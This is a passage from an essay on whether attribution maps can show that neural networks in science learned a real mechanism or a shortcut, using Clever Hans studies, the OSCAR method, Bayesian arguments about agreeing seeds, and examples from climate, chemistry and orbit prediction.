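A source tag is easy to recognise once a map has marked it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help someone detect a shortcut they don't already know about. The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

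To confirm that a network relied on the planted signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the answers changed to the class with the signal, they counted the network as relying on the shortcut. For a clean network, the figure had to be below 10% for every class and all three signals. They then measured the similarity of maps with SSIM. The results for the tag and the plain gradient were:

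| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of an image with the tag, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Clean network's map of an image with the tag, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Shortcut network's map against clean network's map, image without the tag | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The first two rows are close. For the dogs, the clean network's maps resembled a map of the tag more than the shortcut network's maps did, so a user who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude, wrongly, that a clean network relied on it. For the blurred background, none of the four attribution methods reliably revealed the shortcut, even to someone who knew about it.

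The third row matters most for unknown shortcuts, because a user who doesn't know about the tag may only have images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert such a user. But a similarity of 0.37 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of two clean networks trained from different seeds would be. In the chest X-ray experiments of Arun and colleagues, re-training alone could reduce SSIM to that level.

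Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a more basic problem, which is that these scores can make a useless method look almost as good as a perfect one. In their simulated test, a map of pure noise had a similarity of 0.965 to the ideal map, while a perfect method scored 1.

In their user study, which does not depend on SSIM, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The median rating of a shortcut network was 4 when participants saw no explanation. It was 3 when they saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they knew that there might be a shortcut. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the network. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, knew about possible shortcuts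 and used TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept the user has defined in advance.

Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the maps contain information that people can't see. For each planted signal, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean ones from different starting weights on images of simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell shortcut networks from clean ones, using the integrated gradients maps of 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. It was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% on the other. On the second dataset, it did almost as well with images that contained no planted signal and belonged to an unaffected class, whose maps showed nothing obvious to a person.

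The reply therefore shows that a shortcut can leave a trace in the maps that recurs from seed to seed, and that the maps contain more information than Adebayo and colleagues' scores suggested. But it doesn't give the engineer in their scenario a way to use that information. The classifier needed 140 networks whose status was already known, so the trace is little use to an auditor with a single network and an unknown shortcut. The classifier may also have detected that a network had been trained on altered images, rather than that it relied on the alteration.

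### Separate, hidden and diffuse shortcuts

How well a map exposes a shortcut depends largely on where the shortcut lies in the input. The three weather examples below are constructed.

A shortcut is easiest to find when it is in a different part of the image from the mechanism. For example, a network might estimate the strength of tropical storms from satellite pictures, and the agency that monitors most of the strongest storms might print its logo in the corner of its pictures. If the network uses the logo, its attribution map will mark the corner, where there is no weather. The horse tags and the side markers on X-rays were shortcuts of this kind.

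A shortcut in the same place as the mechanism is hidden. Suppose a new satellite instrument leaves faint stripes in its temperature readings of the tropical Pacific, and Seattle happened to have more warm winters after its launch. For four neighbouring rows of the grid, one network might respond to the warmth of the water and another to the stripes:

$$f_{\text{warmth}} = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4), \qquad f_{\text{stripes}} = \tfrac14(x_1-x_2+x_3-x_4).$$

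The absolute gradient is ¼ in every row for both networks, so both maps mark the tropical Pacific equally. The signed gradients differ because the second network's alternate between positive and negative. A scientist could see the alternation at full resolution if training noise didn't hide it, but probably wouldn't look for it after finding the expected region.

Hidden shortcuts also occur in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks trained to detect particular shortcuts to check datasets of COVID-19 X-rays. Image sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative cases in COVIDx, a widely available dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. If a network classified cases by the sharpness of the lungs, its map would mark the lungs even though the network was using a shortcut.

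Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found a hidden shortcut in a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each image with images of defect-free products. The detector's pixel maps mostly marked the real defect, with some relevance in the background. When the team divided the scores by spatial frequency as well as by pixel, they found that the background scores came mainly from very fine detail. Shrinking the images with a better method, which removes such detail, raised the share of defects that the detector missed from 4% to 26%. Climate scientists could divide their scores by spatial scale in the same way, which would expose the stripes in the Pacific example.

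An attribution map can hide a shortcut that is spread over the whole input. Suppose the warming trend had been left in the Seattle network's 4,050 grid cells. Half of the network's output comes from 50 cells in the tropical Pacific, and the other half comes from the average temperature of all 4,050 cells, which reveals how recent the year is. If each half is spread evenly over its cells, a tropical Pacific cell scores about 80 times as much as any other cell. The map then shows a bright tropical Pacific and an almost blank ocean elsewhere, although half of the forecast comes from the trend.

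Adding up the scores outside the expected region can reveal a diffuse shortcut. In the example, they come to 49% of the output, which is not obvious from looking at the map. The season can also be a diffuse shortcut, because ocean temperatures across an entire hemisphere indicate the month. Removing the trend and the seasonal cycle before training, where possible, is safer than relying on a map to reveal them.

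### When every seed learns the same shortcut

Re-training reveals what varies between training runs, but a shortcut in the data is available to every run, and networks tend to use it each time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this as simplicity bias, meaning that when several cues predict the label, networks tend to prefer those that are easy to fit, such as background textures, colour casts and watermarks.

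Even without such a preference, ordinary error minimisation can lead every run to the same shortcut. Let the outcome be $s$, with a variance of 1, and give a linear model two inputs:

$$x_1 = s + e_1, \qquad x_2 = s + e_2.$$

The first is a noisy measurement of the real cause, with a noise variance of 1. The second is a shortcut that happens to follow the outcome more closely in the training data, with a noise variance of only 0.25. If the two kinds of noise are independent of each other and of $s$, the model with the smallest error is

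$$f = \tfrac16\,x_1 + \tfrac23\,x_2.$$

Every run that converges on enough data reaches these weights, so the maps are identical across seeds, and averaging them over 30 networks gives the same map. All the networks rely on the shortcut four times as strongly as on the cause.

The model's mean squared error is 0.17 on data like the training set. When the shortcut is no longer related to the outcome but varies as much as before, the error rises to 1.28, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting the average outcome. More seeds or more data of the same kind would not have revealed this problem.

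Comparing different kinds of model is a better check, because the same cues aren't always easy for all of them to learn. For example, the Fisher vector classifier used the horse tags, but the neural network trained for the same task did not. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every detector it studied relied on shortcuts in at least some cases, each in its own way, and that combining the detectors reduced the effect. But using different models doesn't help when a shortcut is easy for all of them to learn. In the COVID-19 experiments, the simpler models generalised as badly as the main network.

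### Shortcuts from pre-training

Many scientists build on a pre-trained network, as the researchers did in the image-authenticity experiment. Such a network can learn a shortcut during pre-training, before the scientists have collected any data of their own.

Kauffmann and colleagues studied PubMedCLIP, a network pre-trained on medical images. A classifier built on its features distinguished COVID-19 X-rays from others with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. The classifier made no mistakes on images from the American hospital that supplied only negative cases. But on the more varied images from the other source, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of patients without the disease.

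To find out why, they used a version of LRP for pairs of images, which marks the parts that make a network treat two images as similar. PubMedCLIP treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because they had similar text printed on them. This analysis works directly on the pre-trained network, so it needs no classifier or record of which hospital an image came from.

The team found different shortcuts in three general-purpose networks. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to match altered versions of the same picture, relied on the truck itself. For pictures of people holding fish, all three networks responded to the people and barely to the fish.

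Kauffmann and colleagues then tested classifiers built on these networks. Adding the logo to every truck picture, so that it no longer distinguished garbage trucks, reduced CLIP's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they tested only fish pictures that included people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. The losses are moderate, and the second test also changed the set of test pictures. But an ordinary supervised network was generally more stable under the same changes, so the shortcuts are the more likely cause.

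If a scientist freezes a pre-trained network and trains ten classifiers on top of it, all ten inherit whatever its features emphasise or leave out. Their maps may then agree as closely as those in the image-authenticity experiment while all ten classifiers rely on the same shortcut. Repeating the work with a network pre-trained by a different method is more informative than training ten more classifiers with new seeds. Even that would not have revealed the missing fish, because all three methods had the same weakness.

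### Comparing networks with different targets

If the likely shortcut is known, a scientist can train a second network to predict the shortcut itself and see whether its map resembles the first network's. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* developed this idea into a method called OSCAR, which compares three networks:

- the task network under investigation, for example one that identifies blond hair in photographs of faces;
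- a shortcut network that predicts the suspected shortcut, here whether the person is a man or a woman;
- a reference network trained for the original task on data in which the shortcut is roughly balanced.

For each network and test image, OSCAR divides the attribution map into regions and ranks them by their average score. It then takes each region's median rank over all the images. If the task network ($T$) relies on the shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the shortcut network ($S$) more than their shared resemblance to the reference network ($B$) would explain. A partial correlation measures this:

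$$\rho_{TS\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TS}-\rho_{TB}\,\rho_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{SB}^2)}}.$$

For example, a correlation of 0.80 between the task and shortcut networks becomes 0.73 if each correlates with the reference at 0.50, but only 0.28 if each correlates with it at 0.85. In the second case, most of the resemblance comes from features that all three networks share, such as a tendency to mark the centre of the face.

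In the experiment with faces, 9,950 of the 10,000 training photographs showed blond women or men who weren't blond. The partial correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet50. A similar experiment with chest X-rays, in which fluid around the lungs was associated with the patient's sex, gave 0.91. As the researchers added exceptions to the training data, up to 40%, the correlation fell below zero for the faces and towards zero for the X-rays. They suggest that the results differ because signs of sex are local in a face but spread across a chest X-ray, though they acknowledge that the networks may not follow this human explanation.

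Showing that a network has information about a shortcut doesn't show that the network relies on that shortcut. A simple classifier could predict sex from the internal features of the biased face network with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.97 with the balanced network, even though that network was much more accurate for the worst-affected group. Unlike this test, OSCAR's correlation separated the two networks.

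OSCAR's correlations are stable across seeds, which makes the diagnosis more credible, but these stable correlations are evidence of a shortcut. The researchers tested their stability only on the face photographs, and the test was mild because every network started from the same kind of pre-trained weights.

The best evidence that OSCAR found the right regions comes from an intervention in which the researchers reduced the influence of regions it linked to the shortcut and increased that of regions it linked to the task. For the ResNet50 on faces, accuracy in the worst-affected group rose from 21% to 75%, whereas shuffled versions of the same adjustments left it at 21% on average. On the X-rays it rose only from 26% to 30%, and with a second architecture it fell slightly. Locating a shortcut evidently helps much less when the shortcut is diffuse.

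OSCAR's test probably overstates statistical significance because it shuffles the regions as if they were independent. The Grad-CAM maps come from a coarse grid, so neighbouring regions have similar scores. The method also requires labels for the suspected shortcut and images that line up with one another.

A ranking over the whole dataset can miss a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the comparison for each image and groups images with similar results. Across five datasets, this method found several distinct patterns within a single dataset, with different error rates. One overall map would have blended these patterns.

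Ocean maps suit OSCAR because they line up with one another and each has a known year. To check the Seattle forecasts for a warming shortcut, a scientist could train the task network on the original temperatures and the reference network on detrended ones. The shortcut network would predict the year, as in the other study by Barnes and colleagues. High partial correlation would suggest that the forecasts use the trend. But OSCAR compares only where the relevance lies, so it could miss a shortcut in the same place as the mechanism. If all three networks relied on the tropical Pacific, one for its warmth and another for its trend, their rankings could be almost identical.

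## How much an expected map should count as evidence

An attribution map that highlights the tropical Pacific can come from a network that learned how El Niño works or from one that relies on a hidden shortcut. The map can still be some evidence that the network learned the mechanism. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how often a shortcut would have produced the same map.

### Weighing one map

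Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the network relies on the mechanism, $S$ the hypothesis that it relies on a shortcut, and $M$ the observation that its map shows the expected pattern. If $H$ and $S$ are the only possibilities, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(H\mid M)}{P(S\mid M)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(M\mid H)}{P(M\mid S)}.$$

The odds after seeing the map equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence.

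The same map can be weak or strong evidence that a network learned the mechanism, depending on how often a network that learned a shortcut would produce it. Suppose the mechanism and the shortcut are equally likely beforehand, and a network that learned the mechanism would show the expected pattern 90% of the time. If a network with a shortcut would show it 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the probability of the mechanism rises from 0.5 to only 0.6. If a network with a shortcut would show it 10% of the time, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 0.9.

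A closer fit between the map and the mechanism would add little evidence. Even if the mechanism were certain to produce the pattern, seeing it would raise the probability of the mechanism only from 0.5 to 0.625, because a shortcut would still produce it 60% of the time. If the mechanism produces the pattern 90% of the time, a missing pattern is more informative. It is four times as likely under a shortcut (40% against 10%) and would lower the probability of the mechanism from 0.5 to 0.2.

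The 60% is invented, but scientists could estimate the real figure by planting shortcuts, as Adebayo and colleagues did. For the Seattle forecasts, they could leave the warming trend in the ocean temperatures and shuffle the year-to-year anomalies, so that only the trend predicts the outcome. If the maps for 12 of 20 networks trained on these data still marked the tropical Pacific, 60% would be about right for that shortcut. The estimate would not cover shortcuts nobody had thought of. A network can also rely on both the mechanism and a shortcut, so a full calculation would need more than two hypotheses.

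### Ten agreeing seeds

If ten networks trained from different seeds all show the expected pattern, each one contributes a separate factor of 1.5 only if, among networks that rely on a shortcut, one network's map gives no information about the next one's. Multiplying the ten factors gives about 58, which would raise the probability of the mechanism from 0.5 to 0.98. But networks that differ only in their seed share their training data and architecture, so they probably share the shortcut too.

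Suppose half of all possible shortcuts are hidden in the same place as the mechanism and produce the expected pattern just as often, 90% of the time. The other half lie elsewhere and produce it 30% of the time. The average is still 60%. If all the networks use whichever shortcut the data contain, the likelihood ratio after $n$ agreeing maps is

$$\frac{0.9^n}{0.5\times 0.9^n + 0.5\times 0.3^n} = \frac{2}{1+(1/3)^n},$$

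which can never exceed 2.

| Agreeing networks | Ratio if the maps were independent | Probability of the mechanism | Ratio if the networks share a shortcut | Probability of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.69 | 1.80 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.77 | 1.93 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 58 | 0.98 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

The second and third networks are worth training because their maps make a shortcut outside the expected region much less likely. The other seven add almost nothing. The ten maps also raise the probability of a hidden shortcut from 0.25 to 0.33, because the agreement is as likely under a hidden shortcut as under the mechanism. The scientist can get beyond a ratio of 2 only by making hidden shortcuts rarer, for example by removing the trend from the data.

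*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) describes an investigator questioning a room of people who either all saw a murder or all did not, and who have committed to giving the same answer. Once one of them has named a suspect, the investigator learns nothing more by questioning the others. Ten networks with the same hidden shortcut are nearly as redundant, since their maps differ only by the noise that varies between seeds.

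### Which rival a change could rule out

Philosophers of science call agreement between different experiments or models "robustness", and they disagree about when it supports a claim. An older argument by William Wimsatt resembles the multiplication over seeds. If ten methods each have a 60% chance of being wrong, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 0.6%.

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* argues that independence is the wrong standard, because some of the best evidence in science doesn't meet it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected that the cause was peculiar to that plant, but pollen from other plants moved too. Then he tried powdered minerals, which also moved, so the cause could not be a vital force in living matter. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and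 the lighting. Most of these experiments were nearly identical to earlier ones, and a fault in one could easily have affected the others. They were still good evidence for Einstein's explanation, that the liquid's molecules were hitting the particles, because each change ruled out a rival explanation.

On Schupbach's account, a new observation does this work if the favoured hypothesis explains it well and a surviving rival would instead have explained its absence. He measures how well a hypothesis $h$ explains an observation $e$ by

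$$\mathcal{E}(e,h)=\frac{P(h\mid e)-P(h\mid \text{not } e)}{P(h\mid e)+P(h\mid \text{not } e)},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Ideally, the favoured hypothesis scores close to 1 for the observation and the rival scores close to 1 for its absence. When a shortcut produces the expected map 60% of the time, the scores are only 0.5 and 0.33. When a shortcut produces it 10% of the time, both are 0.8.

So the thing to ask about a set of agreeing maps is which rival each change could have removed:

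| What the scientist changes | Explanation this can rule out | Explanation it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| The seed | The pattern is an accident of one training run | Every run learns the same shortcut |
| The architecture | The pattern comes from the network's design | The shortcut is easy for every design to learn |
| The attribution method | The pattern is a fault of one method | The methods share a fault, or the network uses a shortcut |
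| The target, such as another city's weather | The pattern appears whatever the network predicts | A shortcut predicts this particular target |
| The data, by removing a suspected shortcut | The pattern depends on that shortcut | The data contain another shortcut |

A team that can train ten networks would usually learn more from three seeds in each of three conditions than from ten seeds in one condition.

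Comparing attribution methods is the easiest change to make because it needs no re-training. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose that scientists trust an explanation only if different methods agree on it. Each method must first give similar explanations for similar models. The methods must also give different explanations for clearly different models, which would exclude an edge detector. The first requirement is risky for re-trained networks because Schuster and Boge suggest judging the similarity of models mainly by their outputs. By that measure, the two-cell models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) count as the same model on real data, so a method that correctly gave them different maps would fail. Schuster and Boge allow for more sophisticated measures of similarity, and they accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

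Harris doubts that Schupbach's reasoning carries over from experiments to models. Molecular collisions would directly cause mineral dust to move, but a treatment's ability to eradicate a disease does not cause an epidemiological model to predict it. To explain why several models agree, we also have to assume that they are adequate for the question and that this is not luck. Attribution maps require a further assumption, because El Niño's influence on Seattle explains a bright tropical Pacific only if the networks learned that influence and the attribution method shows what they learned.

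She also argues that the account fails whenever the models make incompatible assumptions. If the differences matter, at most one model can be right for the right reasons, so "they are all adequate" cannot be the explanation. If the differences don't matter, the models must agree, and no rival explanation predicts otherwise. In her view, a researcher who doesn't know whether the differences matter is no better off. This last step seems doubtful, because such a researcher gives some probability to both possibilities and so has both a favoured explanation and a rival to test. Scientists who swap one architecture for another are usually in this position, since they rarely know beforehand whether the map will change.

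Harris also gives an example where agreement counts as evidence even though Schupbach's account doesn't apply. An investigator knows that exactly one person in a room witnessed the murder, but not who. If everyone independently names the same suspect, the real witness must have named that suspect too. Agreement between very different architectures could be reassuring in the same way, even if only one of them suits the problem. But the investigator must have no reason to suspect collusion, and networks trained on the same data share a source, like people who have all read the same newspaper.

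A similar question arises in the debate over climate models. Lloyd, in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, defends a kind of robustness in which differently built models, each with independent support, repeatedly produce a successful result. In earlier work, which Schupbach cites, she points to 14 climate models that all include rising greenhouse gases as a key cause of warming. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, examines predictions instead. She concludes that when today's models agree about future climate, the arguments she considers do not show that the prediction is likely to be true, or even that scientists should be much more confident in it. Dethier describes this as the apparent consensus about predictions, but attributes the problem to the reliance on agreement and expects other uses of the same models to be more informative.

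Lloyd and Parker can both be right, because support for a shared cause is different from support for a forecast. Lloyd's argument is more promising for a claim about mechanism, but it fits neural networks poorly. A climate model has explicit equations for how greenhouse gases absorb radiation, which physicists can test separately. Nobody has labelled any part of the Seattle network as an atmospheric wave, and ten such networks are known to share only their design and their data.

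### Choosing the map that looks right

The calculations so far assume that the scientist made one map per network and reported it. The retinal organoid team had eight attribution methods and three architectures, so it could make 24 maps of the same image. Suppose a team in that position expects a certain pattern and publishes only a map that shows it. If each map from a shortcut network has a 10% chance of showing the pattern, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent maps shows it is $1-0.9^k$.

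| Maps tried | Chance that a shortcut produces at least one match | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 57% | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 24 | 92% | 1.1 | 0.52 |

Related methods often give similar maps, so the real loss would be smaller. But a reader who sees one published map usually can't tell how many others the team looked at.

The choice of baseline gives scientists the same freedom. When Mamalakis and colleagues compared baselines, the tropical Pacific received high attribution scores with one and almost none with another. Several baselines are defensible, so a scientist who hoped to see the tropics highlighted could justify using the one that did so.

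Scientists also choose which cases to average. The Seattle team averaged the maps of predictions that were both confident and correct, a reasonable way to look for the source of a network's skill. But if the tropical Pacific stood out just as much in the maps of confident predictions that were wrong, its prominence would do little to explain why the other predictions were correct. Publishing both averages would let readers check whether the region stands out in both.

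Deciding when to stop is probably the most innocent kind of selection. If a map marks the wrong ocean, a scientist looks for a bug, a bad setting or a fault in the data, and publishes once a map marks the right one. Mamalakis and colleagues recommend using maps in this way to find and repair flawed networks, which is good engineering. But a search that continues until the expected pattern appears will end with that pattern whether the network uses the mechanism or a shortcut, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Checking the conclusions under other training settings, as Barnes and colleagues did in the year-prediction study, makes this much less of a worry.

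### Stating the pattern in advance

An obvious remedy is to write down the expected pattern before computing any maps. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that explanations based on attribution methods must make testable predictions, like any other scientific explanation. They compare untested explanations to the "just so stories" that critics see in some evolutionary biology, where someone who tries hard enough can always find a reason why a trait was useful. A testable hypothesis must be precise enough that scientists can say which results would make them reject it.

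For the Seattle forecasts, a good prediction would specify the attribution method, the baseline, the months to average, the share of the total score that must fall in a marked region, and the result that would count as failure. "The tropical Pacific will matter" is too vague. In the example with eight methods, choosing one in advance raises the likelihood ratio from 1.8 back to 9.

A more detailed prediction can provide stronger evidence. Suppose the scientist also predicts that warm water in the region will raise the forecast. The mechanism might produce this fuller pattern 80% of the time instead of 90%, and a shortcut 30% of the time instead of 60%. The ratio then rises from 1.5 to 2.7, and the probability of the mechanism from 0.60 to 0.73. Added detail strengthens the evidence only if it lowers the shortcut's percentage by a larger proportion than the mechanism's.

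Stating the pattern in advance corrects for the scientist's choices, but it doesn't rule out hidden shortcuts. A shortcut in the tropical Pacific that produces the expected map would do so no matter when the scientist wrote down the prediction.

The remedy is also weaker when the mechanism is already well known. Boge and Mosig discuss networks that identify tumours with faulty DNA repair from images of tissue. In one study, heatmaps marked mucus-rich regions, which pathologists already linked to such tumours. The interpretation of the heatmaps relied on that knowledge, so in Boge and Mosig's view the heatmaps could not be used as a new test of it, only to check whether the network's predictions involved factors that fit the existing theory. Similarly, El Niño's influence on North American winters was established long before anyone trained a network on it. A map that marks the tropical Pacific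 is evidence about the network but adds very little to the case for the influence itself.

An unexpected pattern would be more interesting, but scientists can't write it down beforehand. In a later study by Toms and colleagues, for example, maps for temperatures over Central America highlighted the sea off eastern Japan. To test such a pattern, scientists can split the data, explore one part freely, write down the pattern they find, and then train new networks on the other part to see whether it returns. A shortcut present in both parts would still pass this test, so the second part should ideally come from another instrument, hospital or climate model.

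### What a map can contribute

Researchers who use attribution maps disagree about how much to expect from them. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) have the most ambitious programme. In their perspective *Explainable AI*, they argue that scientists can combine attribution methods with causal reasoning to learn from networks that outperform existing theory. In their best example, researchers used SHAP to find the structures that mattered most in a turbulent flow, then trained a control system with a reward based on those structures. The system controlled the flow very effectively.

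Much of the evidence in this example, however, comes from acting on the flow. SHAP measures influence on a network's output, so the control experiment was needed to show that the marked structures were useful in the flow itself. Vinuesa and colleagues accept that some attribution maps explain nothing and call for validation with measures of faithfulness and stability. Those measures would identify many bad maps, but they would not detect a shortcut that all the networks share.

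Mamalakis and colleagues are more cautious. They expect maps to motivate new research but say that a map cannot prove a physical mechanism, because correlation does not imply causation. This is sensible, since a false lead does little harm if someone tests it before believing it. But no single observation proves a mechanism, and a map that a shortcut would rarely produce is stronger evidence than one that any network would produce. The difference also affects how much testing is needed. Suppose one in ten candidate mechanisms is real, and maps support real candidates with probability 0.9. If maps support false candidates with probability 0.6, they would support 63 of every 100 candidates, only nine of them real. If that probability were 0.1, they would support 18, and half of those would be real.

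Freiesleben and colleagues want to estimate associations, which is a weaker goal than identifying a mechanism. These estimates can come with a margin of error, which gives a precise meaning to a claim such as "the tropical Pacific carries information about Seattle's winters". But a mechanism and a shortcut both create associations, so even a perfectly estimated association may be equally likely under either, with a likelihood ratio of 1.

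According to Boge and Mosig, the philosopher Sullivan holds that a lack of evidence linking a model to its target, rather than the model's opacity, limits our understanding of the world through it. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation in cities, for which evidence about how people choose where to live matters far more than how a programmer implements the model. On this view, the case for El Niño rests on decades of measurements and atmospheric physics, and an attribution map only helps to connect a network to that case.

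Räz and Beisbart reply that this is true only for a weak kind of understanding. Boge and Mosig agree that evidence alone is not enough. Their example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It is closely linked to excellent evidence, about 170,000 known structures, but its predictions don't explain why proteins fold as they do. Räz and Beisbart think an explanation would require understanding how the network works in general, while Boge and Mosig think knowing which information the network uses can be enough.

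They illustrate this with an example from particle physics, where researchers found out what a network had learned without making a map. The network had to separate interesting collisions from background. Giving it extra quantities calculated from physical laws hardly improved its performance, which suggests that it was already computing them from the raw data. When researchers statistically removed the information about such quantities from the data, its performance collapsed. A network that ignored this information should have kept most of its performance, so the collapse is strong evidence against that explanation. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the network used a close proxy, because removing a quantity from the data also weakens anything correlated with it.

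## From the right inputs to the right mechanism

Two networks can use the same information in opposite ways. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the temperature anomalies of two ocean regions, in °C, and two networks forecast the anomaly in a coastal city as

$$f = x_1 + x_2, \qquad g = x_1 + x_2 - 3x_1(x_1-1)^2.$$

When both regions are 1 °C above normal, both networks forecast 2 °C above normal, and their maps are identical. The gradient and input times gradient give each region a score of 1, and so do integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP with a baseline of zero. But if the first region were 2 °C above normal, $f$ would forecast 3 °C above normal and $g$ would forecast 3 °C below.

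Maps or forecasts for other months could expose the difference, if the data include months that differ enough. A single map shows only where the inputs that mattered were. A claim about mechanism concerns the computation, meaning which outcome follows from each combination of inputs, including combinations nobody has observed.

### The wrong rule behind perfect predictions

In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks that predict which molecules bind to a protein learn the reason for the binding. To know the right answer in advance, they invented 16 rules that each defined binding by the presence or absence of up to four chemical groups. They labelled real molecules by these rules, with 1,200 molecules for every combination of groups, and kept about 10% for testing.

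They then scored each atom with integrated gradients. To see how well the scores picked out the atoms in the rule, they calculated the chance that an atom in the rule scores higher than an atom outside it, which is 1 for a perfect map and 0.5 for a random one. The same measure, applied to whole molecules, rates the predictions. One of their two kinds of network had these results:

| Rule for binding | Predictions | Atom scores |
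|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Suspected rule for a real protein, ADRB2 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

A poor atom score could mean that the network had learned the wrong rule or that integrated gradients described the network badly. To find out which, the team altered molecules near the wrongly marked atoms. One molecule satisfied the rule with three groups, and the network gave it a 97% probability of binding. Adding a carbon atom between the amine and the wrongly marked atoms cut this to 20%, although the molecule still satisfied the rule. The team found at least one such failure for every rule without a high atom score. They searched by hand, so the results don't show how common these failures are, but they suggest that the maps accurately reflected what the networks had learned.

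In the ADRB2 case, the suspected rule requires a benzene ring joined by two carbon atoms to a charged amine. The team relabelled 15,224 molecules by this rule. The network made perfect predictions on the test molecules, but its maps consistently marked only the amine, which was presumably almost enough to identify the positive molecules in that dataset. The network still gave one molecule a 99.5% probability of binding after a small change to the molecule broke the rule. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) also reports accurate predictions but poor atom scores for simpler models, including logistic regression.

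Scientists in other fields could use the relabelling step to test their data. For the Seattle forecasts, they could replace the real winter temperatures with values calculated from the tropical Pacific alone and train a new network on them. If its map also marked other oceans, the network would be using them as proxies even though the tropical Pacific was the only cause. The map from the real forecasts would then be poor evidence about causes.

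Even a perfect atom score would not show how the network combines those atoms to make a prediction, and McCloskey and colleagues acknowledge that attribution scores don't capture interactions. Suppose one network classifies a molecule as positive only if it has an amine, an ether and a phenyl, and another does so if it has at least two of them. For a molecule with all three groups, SHAP with a baseline of no groups gives each group a third of the credit in both networks, even though the networks classify every molecule with exactly two of the groups differently.

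### Orbits without gravity

A network that predicts orbits from past positions can hardly rely on the wrong inputs, because it has no others. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the next positions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses. Newton's law explains why they have that shape, and it also applies to other problems. In this law, the force between a planet and the sun depends on their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ between them:

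$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

If the transformer had already learned to calculate forces, a few examples should have been enough to teach it to report them. The team gave it the true forces for 1% of the data from our own solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. When the team gave a comparison model the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, the same procedure recovered the correct law.

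That comparison favours the second model. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a small planet's orbit hardly depends on that mass, so the transformer may have had no way to work it out. The transformer did have the positions, though, which are all it needed to get the force's dependence on distance right.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the transformer received those positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained their own transformers on simpler orbits, with coordinates as ordinary numbers, and varied how many past positions each one could use. They then checked how well a linear formula could recover physical quantities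 from the network's internal activity, where 1 is a perfect fit:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

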